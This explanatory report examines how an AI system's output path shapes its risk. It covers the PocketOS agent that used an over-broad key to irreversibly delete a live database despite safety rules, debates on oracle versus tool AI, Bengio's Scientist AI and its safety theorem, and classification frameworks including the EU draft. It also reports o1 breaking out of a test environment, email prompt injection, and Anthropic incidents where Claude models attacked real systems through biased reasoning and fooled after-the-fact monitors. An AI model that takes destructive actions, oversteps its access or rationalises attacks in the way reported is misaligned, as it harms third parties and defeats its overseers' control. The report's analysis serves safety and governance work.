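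The agent didn't need a tool for deleting databases. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a digital key stored on the user's computer, then sent Railway a single command that named the storage to delete. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said his company had given the agent explicit safety rules. These rules, like the refund policy in *τ-bench*, were instructions to the model, and they didn't stop it from sending the command.

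The key's permissions explain the harm better than the label "general action tool", which is correct but also applies to the tools in many harmless coding sessions. The key gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers keys limited to a single project or environment. A key limited to the test environment should not have been able to delete the live database.

The mistake was so serious because the agent deleted PocketOS's storage through Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect at once and could not be undone. If it had made the same deletion through Railway's website, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo it.

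The loss was irreversible for the company but not for Railway, which later restored the data. Crane had said that the backups were gone too, and the company had begun to rebuild its records from payments, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab explains that the command had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps separate copies for disasters.

Railway (2026) has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The delay lets customers correct a mistake if someone notices it in time, but it doesn't prevent the outage in the meantime.

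Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no keys on the user's computer. He writes that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because Railway already had safer routes in April, and the agent bypassed them because it could run commands and read a powerful key. A narrow set of tools limits an agent only if the agent doesn't also have a general tool and a key that give it access to the same systems.

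## Would an AI that only answers questions be safer?

PocketOS lost its database because an agent could run commands. If the agent could only have given advice, an engineer would have had to read "delete this storage" and carry it out, and might have noticed that the storage belonged to the live service. Some researchers have proposed the same restriction for AI far more capable than today's, so that it would only answer questions and people would do everything else.

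### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described four "castes" of very capable AI. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the book, describes an oracle as an AI that only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue broad, long-term goals. A tool resembles ordinary software and has no goals of its own.

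Suppose a hospital wants fewer deaths from sepsis:

| Caste | What it might do for the hospital | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers a question about which change in treatment would save the most patients | Advisory |
| Genie | Resets every alarm threshold when a manager orders it to, then stops | Controlling until it has carried out the command |
| Sovereign | Runs patient care for years to keep deaths low | Controlling, with no end date |
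| Tool | Calculates each patient's risk | Depends on where the result goes |

The manager approves the genie's task as a whole but not each step within it. A coding agent that works through a request and then stops operates in much the same way. The tool doesn't fit the sequence, because Bostrom defines it by what the software lacks rather than by what happens to its output. For example, the same risk calculation could appear on a doctor's screen or start a drug pump.

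### Karnofsky's case for tools, and Yudkowsky's reply

The best-known argument for building tools is older than Bostrom's book. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, complained, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

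*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it.

Karnofsky thought that much more capable AI could work the same way. A tool and an agent might both calculate which action scores highest on some measure. The agent would then take that action, while the tool would describe it to the user, along with its likely results and some alternatives. He also distinguished tools from oracles, because an oracle could still be an agent whose goal is to answer questions. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded that the institute had not clearly addressed the point in its published writing.

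Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He called the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" and argued that Google Maps is a poor guide to how one would behave. Drivers already know what makes a route good, mainly a short travel time, and they can see the whole route on a map. A plan to cure cancer has too many consequences for anyone to read through. The program would have to choose which ones to mention, and to choose well it would need to understand well what people care about. Giving an AI that understanding is one of the hard problems that tools were supposed to avoid. Yudkowsky still saw tools as one of several designs that AI safety specialists would need to study.

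His reply is strongest against a planner that can consider almost anything. It is much weaker against a program that proposes protein shapes, since chemists know what they want from the answer and can test it in a laboratory.

The case for confining AI to answering questions assumes that the answers affect the world only through people, that people can judge them well enough, and that people will keep this role as AI improves.

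### Do answers affect the world only through people?

If a system has no tools for taking action and no other program acts on its replies, a person must act before an answer can have its intended effect. But the system may have selected the answer because of what it will make that person do.

The online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", if we taboo the words?* describes a program that has to get rid of a patient's disease as cheaply as possible. It reports that the patient will soon die in pain. The patient panics and dies, which makes the report true and eliminates the disease at no cost. The program is advisory by the definition used here, since nothing would have happened if the patient had ignored it. Yet it selected its words for their effect, much as a pump controller selects a rate.

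Someone else in the discussion replies that this program is still built like an agent. A tool would tend to work out its answer separately from deciding how to present it, so it wouldn't look for wording that makes the answer come true. That separation would help, but the content of an honest answer can also change what happens. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses self-fulfilling predictions, where more than one answer would come true if given.

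Suppose a trusted program publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, customers leave their money in the bank and the chance stays at 5%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their savings and the chance rises to 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a program built only to be accurate could publish either, and the bank's survival would depend on which one it published. A program built to be accurate over many years would be even more worrying, because it could improve its record by making the world easier to predict.

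### Can people judge the answers?

Bostrom notes that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 do. For questions like this, a person doesn't need to trust the oracle.

A ten-year plan for a hospital is hard to check. Its effects depend on how thousands of staff and patients respond, and some may appear only after the hospital has closed wards or retrained its nurses. An expert could find an obvious mistake but would struggle to rule out a subtle one. The experiments with radiologists showed that people often accept wrong advice even on much simpler questions.

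The hospital could ask for an explanation, but the explanation would be another answer from the same system. The hospital could also put the question to several oracles and compare their answers, which would expose some errors, but not those that all the oracles share.

One kind of plan removes the reviewer altogether. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better than anything else the person has, so the best plan could be to let the AI act directly. The tool could recommend this without any desire for power, simply because the plan would work better with fewer people involved.

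### Will people keep that position?

People may reach the same conclusion without the AI's help. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI limited to informing people will lose to AI that acts.

One drawback of an AI that only answers questions is that a person has to approve every action, which costs money and takes time. A program that recommends share trades to a human can't compete with one that trades in milliseconds, however good its recommendations are.

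The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a problem, whereas a passive predictor learns from whatever people give it. Gwern even says that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries out responses or actions, and training strengthens those that earn a reward.

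The economic argument has held up well. As earlier sections described, action tools are spreading, and many users of coding agents stop approving each step. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that companies build agents because customers want them. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its makers intend. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

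The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models acquired most of their general knowledge through the passive task of predicting a fixed body of text, but reinforcement learning has since improved them a great deal. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* links it to a rise in the best score on a test of real software problems, from 2% to 71.7% during 2024.

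This shows only that those who remove people gain an advantage, not that doing so is safe. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition between companies and countries favours agents, and they see global coordination as the only way out. They hope agreement would be easier to reach if a safer design offered many of the same benefits as agents.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop a design called Scientist AI.

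A Scientist AI would combine a *world model*, which generates possible explanations of the available data, with an *inference machine*, which uses them to answer questions. A user would supply a question, its context and a possible answer, and the system would return the probability that the answer is correct. It would average over every plausible explanation instead of relying on one. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that a drug is dangerous, the probability it returns would still reflect that danger.

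Bengio and colleagues say that an AI can escape human control only if it combines three properties: intelligence, *affordances* (the actions open to it) and *goal-directedness* (a preference for some outcomes over others). Taking away an oracle's tools limits its affordances. Scientist AI could only output probabilities, which would limit its affordances too, but its designers also want to eliminate goal-directedness. The main question then becomes how training shaped the system rather than where its outputs go. Karnofsky had said that Google Maps has no goal, but he didn't explain how to train a highly capable AI without one.

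A model could pick up goals from the text it learns from, because people with goals write that text. A Scientist AI would therefore treat most text as evidence about its author. If a manufacturer writes that its drug is safe, the system would record that the manufacturer made this claim and separately estimate whether the drug is safe.

To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, a user could ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. In the bank example, only one forecast would then be correct. But it would describe a world slightly different from the real one, where customers do read the forecast.

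Scientists could use such a system without letting it act. It could propose the experiments that best distinguish between competing theories, and people would carry them out. Gwern would probably count choosing an experiment as an action, so the two sides disagree more about whether a useful system needs goals than about what it has to do.

### The 2026 safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical argument for the design. The main requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, which never rewards the predictor for what its predictions cause. Developers couldn't choose between two versions by checking which one had led to better results in use. They could add what they observed to the data for a later version, but only as ordinary facts for the predictor to explain.

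The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If untrained, randomly initialised predictors were sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

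Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks a mental health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

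Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. One misunderstanding about what is harmful to people could cause thousands of wrong judgements at once. They acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that dangerous predictors could be far more common if the harmful errors barely affected the training score. They also say that nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could disprove a low estimate of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. The theorem therefore states precisely what would have to be true, but evidence that those conditions hold has yet to come, and the paper leaves most of the experimental testing to future work.

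The design also includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much. It measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that harm occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the risk is 1% if the system stays silent and 2% if it answers. The log-odds rise by about 0.7, so a limit of 0.5 would block the answer. Ten answers that each add 0.3 would all pass, but if their effects added up, the risk would go from 1% to about 17%. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that developers need a limit on the whole series of answers as well as on each one. The guardrail also relies on silence being safe, which it often isn't for a hospital patient who needs help.

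In an interview with Bengio, Wiblin (2026) raised the objections of critics who doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as on paper. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, because leading companies' systems are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio now believes that developers could turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such an agent, in which separate, auditable code would do the searching and use the tools. The 2026 theorem covers only the predictor, so the agent would need its own safety argument.

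### Why the output path still matters

A system with no goals can still do harm, depending on what someone connects it to. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by writing a short program that prompts it for the next action an agent would take to reach some goal, carries out that action, and includes the result in the next prompt. Every answer might be honest, but the whole system would pursue the user's goal without anyone approving its actions. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes. A predictor with no hidden aims could still get a drug dose wrong, which would matter most if its output went straight to a pump.

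If a system only gives advice, a person can always prevent an answer's intended effect by doing nothing. An organisation can rely on this only if it checks everything that receives the output, including any chat program that loads links automatically. Even then, the usefulness of this safeguard depends on how well the person can judge when to refuse. A bank customer who reads a 90% forecast can leave the money where it is, but can't know that a 5% forecast would have been just as accurate.

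## Why one label does not fit a general-purpose model

A label such as "monitoring" or "controlling" works best for a program with one job, such as FALCON, which announced faults at a nylon plant, or an emergency brake, which slows a car. Even JESQ, which gave advice by day and sent commands by night, had only two output paths, and its builder chose both.

A general-purpose model has no fixed output path. Its developer trains it to produce useful text on almost any subject, and other people later decide where that text goes. A few lines of code could turn Bengio's honest predictor into an agent, and companies routinely do something similar with the models they buy.

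### One model in many products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. Almost all ran on models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A label for one of these models would have to cover a chat assistant, a web browser that makes purchases and a program that updates sales records overnight. Labelling the product instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because nine of the 30 products let customers choose between models from different companies, so the model can change while the output path stays the same.

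One product can also take on several roles. The index grades autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. In one chat product, ordinary conversation is L1, while a "deep research" feature can be anywhere from L3 to L5. ChatGPT Agent answers questions and operates websites from the same chat box. It asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying, but users may still not know in advance which requests will have effects outside the conversation.

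Business products often have different levels of autonomy in design and in use. An employee who builds an agent with HubSpot's Breeze fills in templates and makes most of the choices, which puts the product at L1 to L3. Once the agent is deployed, a change in the customer database can start it with nobody present, which puts it at L5. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work without approval. A buyer who saw only the design screen would underestimate how much the finished agent can do by itself.

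Users and customers also add tools after release. For example, ChatGPT can't open someone's Google Drive until that person enables a Drive tool or gives it access another way. Outsiders sometimes provide such tools before the developer does. Stein found an unofficial Google Calendar tool that appeared in December 2024, before Anthropic added one to its chat product in April 2025 and OpenAI did the same in August. A developer that classified its assistant by its built-in tools in January 2025 would have missed what some users could already do with the model.

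The list of tools isn't enough either, because an agent's autonomy also depends on how people configure it, as Stein points out.

### One afternoon with an office assistant

Suppose the manager of a furniture shop asks an office assistant to summarise a contract with a supplier. According to the summary, the supplier must deliver by 1 March. The manager then tells the assistant to watch her inbox, alert her if the supplier proposes another date, and acknowledge the supplier's messages. When the supplier proposes 15 March, the assistant alerts the manager and replies to the supplier, "Thank you, that works for us."

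| | Summary | Inbox watch | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | The manager | The manager, through a notification | The mail server, which passes it to the supplier |
| If nobody does anything more | Nothing changes | The alert appears, but the delivery date stays the same | The supplier receives what looks like an acceptance |
| Position of the person | The manager decides what to do with the summary | The manager decides how to respond to the alert | Nobody approves the reply, though the manager can read it afterwards |
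| Reach of the tool | Reads one file | Reads one mailbox | Sends email to any address |
| Can someone undo it? | The manager can discard the summary, but not a decision already based on it | The manager can dismiss an alert, but can't recover time lost to a missed message | A second email can retract the reply, but the supplier may have given away the earlier delivery slot |
| Role | Advisory | Monitoring | Controlling |

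The assistant takes on all three roles in an hour with no change to the model. One setting could alter the last role, even if the wording of the reply stayed the same. If the software left the reply in the drafts folder until the manager pressed "send", the assistant would only be advising her on what to write. If the software held the reply for 30 seconds before sending it, she could veto it, but only if she was looking at the screen.

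The shop could label the whole assistant by its riskiest step or by its most common one. Suppose the assistant writes 200 summaries a month and sends three email replies that nobody approves. If the shop labels it "controlling", 200 fairly harmless summaries fall under precautions meant for three emails. The label "advisory" would hide the fact that the assistant sends some emails without approval.

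Labelling each step separately is more accurate, but it can miss how the steps affect each other. Suppose the summary gave the contract date as 15 March by mistake. If the assistant checks new messages against its own summary, the supplier's proposal looks like no change. The manager gets no alert, and the assistant confirms the wrong date. The mistake began in an advisory step, where the manager could have caught it by opening the contract, but it took effect through a step she didn't review.

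Adding a tool can also make an earlier step more dangerous. When the assistant could only alert the manager, a malicious email in her inbox could do little more than mislead her. Once the assistant can send email, that same message might trick it into forwarding the contract to a stranger. The shop would then have all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", even though nobody had changed how the assistant watches the inbox.

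The supplier may use an assistant too. If that assistant reads the reply and books a lorry for 15 March, the two programs have moved the delivery before anyone at either company has checked the change. Six of the 30 products in the index support Agent-to-Agent, a standard for communication between agents. The shop can see that its reply went to the supplier's address, but not whether a person or a program acted on it.

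### Three frameworks that classify uses

Organisations that write classifications have dealt with this mainly by classifying a particular use or product instead of the model.

The framework from the OECD (2022) grades how far an application can act without people:

- **No action autonomy:** a person uses or disregards the output.
- **Low:** the system acts if a person agrees.
- **Medium:** the system acts unless a person vetoes the action.
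- **High:** the system acts without human involvement.

The low and medium levels correspond to the approval gate and the veto. Monitoring has no level of its own, so an alarm gets the same level as an answer that someone requested.

The framework's experts tried it on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They noted that a creative-writing program built on GPT-3 needs different treatment from one that gives medical advice, so they classified only the creative-writing use. They rated it as having low autonomy, but "no action autonomy" seems to fit the framework's definitions better, because a writing program normally just shows its text to the writer.

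A model can have more than one role even within a single use. The same experts rated a system that helps run a factory as having medium autonomy. Its outputs include alerts, dashboard information, production schedules and messages to customers, which probably don't all take effect in the same way.

NIST's *AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024) names 16 activities, such as content synthesis, monitoring, recommendation and process automation, and allows a task to combine several of them. This suits the office assistant, because the summary is content synthesis, watching the inbox is monitoring, and the reply is content creation, perhaps with some process automation.

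By design, the list focuses on the result of an interaction rather than how it is carried out, so it doesn't record whether anyone approves the reply. "Decision making", for example, includes decisions to buy or sell, whether the program places the order or only proposes it.

Theofanos and colleagues also leave open how to measure a system that performs several activities. They expect each activity to need its own measures and call combining them "non-trivial". Suppose 98% of the assistant's summaries are accurate and 70% of its alerts are useful. The average, 84%, doesn't help the manager decide whether to let the assistant send email.

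The AI Agent Index gives most products a range of levels. For platforms where customers build their own agents, it also grades design separately from deployment and assesses the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. This is a sensible precaution, though many customers will build something more limited.

| Framework | What it classifies | Result for the office assistant | What the result leaves out |
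|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | One application | A single level, probably high because of the reply | The summary and the alert don't act at all |
| NIST's list of uses | The activities in a task | Content synthesis, monitoring and content creation | Whether anyone approves the reply |
| AI Agent Index | A product | A range, perhaps L1 to L5 | Which step is at which level |

The index also depends heavily on what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues used documents, websites and demonstrations, and didn't test how the agents behave. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers found no documented way to stop four agents that can run autonomously. Such a control may exist, but a customer reading the same documents wouldn't find it.

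A record of each tool, its approval setting and its permissions would fill most of the gaps in the table. If customers can turn each of ten tools on or off, there are 1,024 possible combinations, too many to label one by one, but the record would need only ten rows. Someone would still have to check for dangerous combinations, such as access to an inbox full of strangers' messages together with a tool that sends email.

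### How consistently people apply the labels

A classification is of limited use if two people give the same system different labels. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports how the CSET experiment mentioned at the beginning tested this. CSET recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each to one classification framework. Participants read short descriptions of three to five systems, such as a missile defence system, a credit-scoring program, an iceberg detector and AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. Aiken counted a label as consistent if at least 65% of participants chose it, and as accurate if it also matched the experts' choice.

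Three of the four frameworks covered only a system's autonomy and impact. The autonomy levels in the best of these were "action", "decision" and "perception", which are similar to the three roles in this report. An action system carries out its decision without a person. A decision system makes a prediction or recommendation but leaves the action to someone else, and a perception system flags information for a person to evaluate.

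Even with these labels, participants classified autonomy consistently and accurately for only two of eight systems, compared with five for impact. On average, participants matched the experts on 73% of impact labels and 48% of autonomy labels. Guessing at random among three levels would match about 33%.

The fourth framework asked about nine features, including the industry, the data and the task, but the extra questions didn't help people agree on autonomy. They answered consistently for only one of the seven systems, Caster, which predicts drug interactions. For Caster, 76% chose medium autonomy, while the experts chose low. The public wasn't necessarily wrong, because the experts also disagreed among themselves to some extent. For that reason, Aiken considers accuracy a weaker measure than consistency.

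The systems named above all have fairly fixed jobs, so people would probably disagree even more about how to classify a general-purpose assistant. The OECD's survey partly supports this. Across 151 complete responses, people classified credit scoring and AlphaGo Zero more consistently than voice assistants and recommendation engines. The OECD concluded that its framework suits specific applications better than generic systems.

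On autonomy alone, however, no more than half of the 26 people who classified the credit-scoring program chose the same answer, while the 17 who classified a voice assistant agreed slightly more. These groups are small, but the result makes sense because a short description of a credit-scoring program may leave out whether a bank employee or a program issues the refusal. Classifiers therefore need to know where a system's output goes as well as what the system is for.

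### How the EU draft treats broadly usable systems

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and AI systems by their risks, according to European Parliament Research. An office assistant is a system, so whether it is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. If a provider could leave that purpose vague, a product that can do almost anything might avoid the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

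The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a system as high-risk if the provider's materials present it as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose is then taken to include them. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude a use that the provider's examples or marketing promote.

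Suppose the office assistant's website offers "help with anything at work" and a promotional video shows it ranking job applicants, while the terms of service forbid its use in hiring. Under the draft, the assistant would be high-risk. To avoid that, the provider would have to drop the video and state the same clear ban on use in hiring in its advertising, instructions and contracts. The law firm William Fry warns providers of general-purpose systems and workplace assistants that contractual exclusions won't protect them without "coherent operational substance".

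The draft also has to separate intended purpose from *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which the AI Act treats as use outside that purpose. Using the assistant to rank job applicants could be either. It is an intended use if the provider's materials leave hiring open as a possible use, and misuse if they consistently exclude it.

In the second case, a customer who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations. A small firm that sets up the assistant to rank applicants could do this without realising it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how these responsibilities pass between companies.

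#### The case for the rule

Providers choose how to advertise their products, and they know more than their customers about how those products work. As Staufer and colleagues point out, a business that deploys an agent can't inspect the behaviour of the underlying model. If broad advertising didn't count as an intended purpose, the maker of a small program that ranks applicants would have heavy duties, while a much larger company could offer the same function inside a general assistant and have none. The rule also relies on documents that an authority can read before anyone is harmed.

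#### The case against it

Most of the assistant's customers may never use it to rank job applicants, but the provider would have to either meet the high-risk duties for the product or prohibit that use for everyone. Staufer and colleagues note that a platform can't anticipate every context in which customers will deploy an agent. A cautious provider might therefore ban many uses that it could have supported well.

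The class also depends on how a provider describes its product, so two assistants with the same model, tools and settings could fall into different classes if one company words its brochure more carefully. Even if the provider rules out hiring uses in writing, a recruiter can still type "rank these applicants" unless the provider also builds the limit into the software.

The rule seems better suited to deciding who is responsible for a use than to describing what an assistant does. Under the draft, human involvement does not affect the classification, as the law firm Arthur Cox also notes. A recruiter who reads the assistant's ranking and one who lets the assistant reject applicants automatically would therefore both be using a high-risk system, even though the applicants could be treated very differently.

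### What a model can detect about its output path

It would help if a model could identify its own role and take more care when its output goes straight to a machine. It has some evidence of that role, including instructions that may describe the product, a description of each tool, and the results of earlier tool calls. In OpenAI's message format, the model also writes the recipient's name.

But much of the output's path comes after that recipient. When the office assistant calls an email tool, the software may send the message, save it as a draft or hold it for 30 seconds. The model could receive the same text in each case, unless the tool's description or reply specifies what the software does. The manager might also have turned off approvals without updating the instructions. A model's statement that a person will check its work is therefore weak evidence that someone will.

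### Real systems in supposed simulations

In 2026, several Claude models acted on false information about where their outputs went. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits.

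Anthropic found the three incidents after reviewing about 141,000 test runs and disclosed them on 30 July. In September it added a fourth, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

| Model | What its written reasoning concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The target was a real company; in some runs, that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued the attack and obtained real data |
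| Claude Mythos 5 | The surroundings were simulated, despite strong signs that they weren't | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it |
| An internal research model | The surroundings were simulated, and later that they were real | Broke into a company's system, then stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in the same depth | Broke into real systems after failing to end its task |

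In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. On that reading, the models attacked real systems because they mistook them, perhaps reasonably, for part of the exercise. The company was also encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

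### Anthropic's revised judgement

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic took a harsher view. It now attributes the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written.

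The revision is based partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the original run and changed the evidence available to it. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, given the same tool results without the earlier part of the run, were much more likely to conclude that the results came from a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often in the middle of the task.

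The experiments also make the July account less encouraging. When researchers restarted the internal research model, it continued its attack in most runs, so the original decision to stop may have been luck.

These tests are better evidence than the transcripts alone, because you can't tell from a transcript whether a stated belief caused an action or merely excused it. But they are still a company's judgement of its own models. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with access to the transcripts and staff.

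A model can behave well without being certain about its surroundings. Suppose it correctly estimates a 5% chance that an apparent simulation is real. If it took the same harmful step in 100 such situations, it would harm real people in about five of them and only make progress on an exercise in the rest. Stopping to ask would usually be the better choice.

A second AI that checks the first can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

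In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of attempts, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time the statement was true, so the figures may not predict what the models would do on a real network.

Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been isolated from the internet as planned. Whoever runs such a test can check the connection directly, which is far more reliable than expecting the model to notice a mistake in its instructions. The company also wants its models to behave well when isolation fails.

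Correct information about the output path wouldn't be enough to prevent unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfigured network can't explain those actions. Opus 4.7 had also correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.
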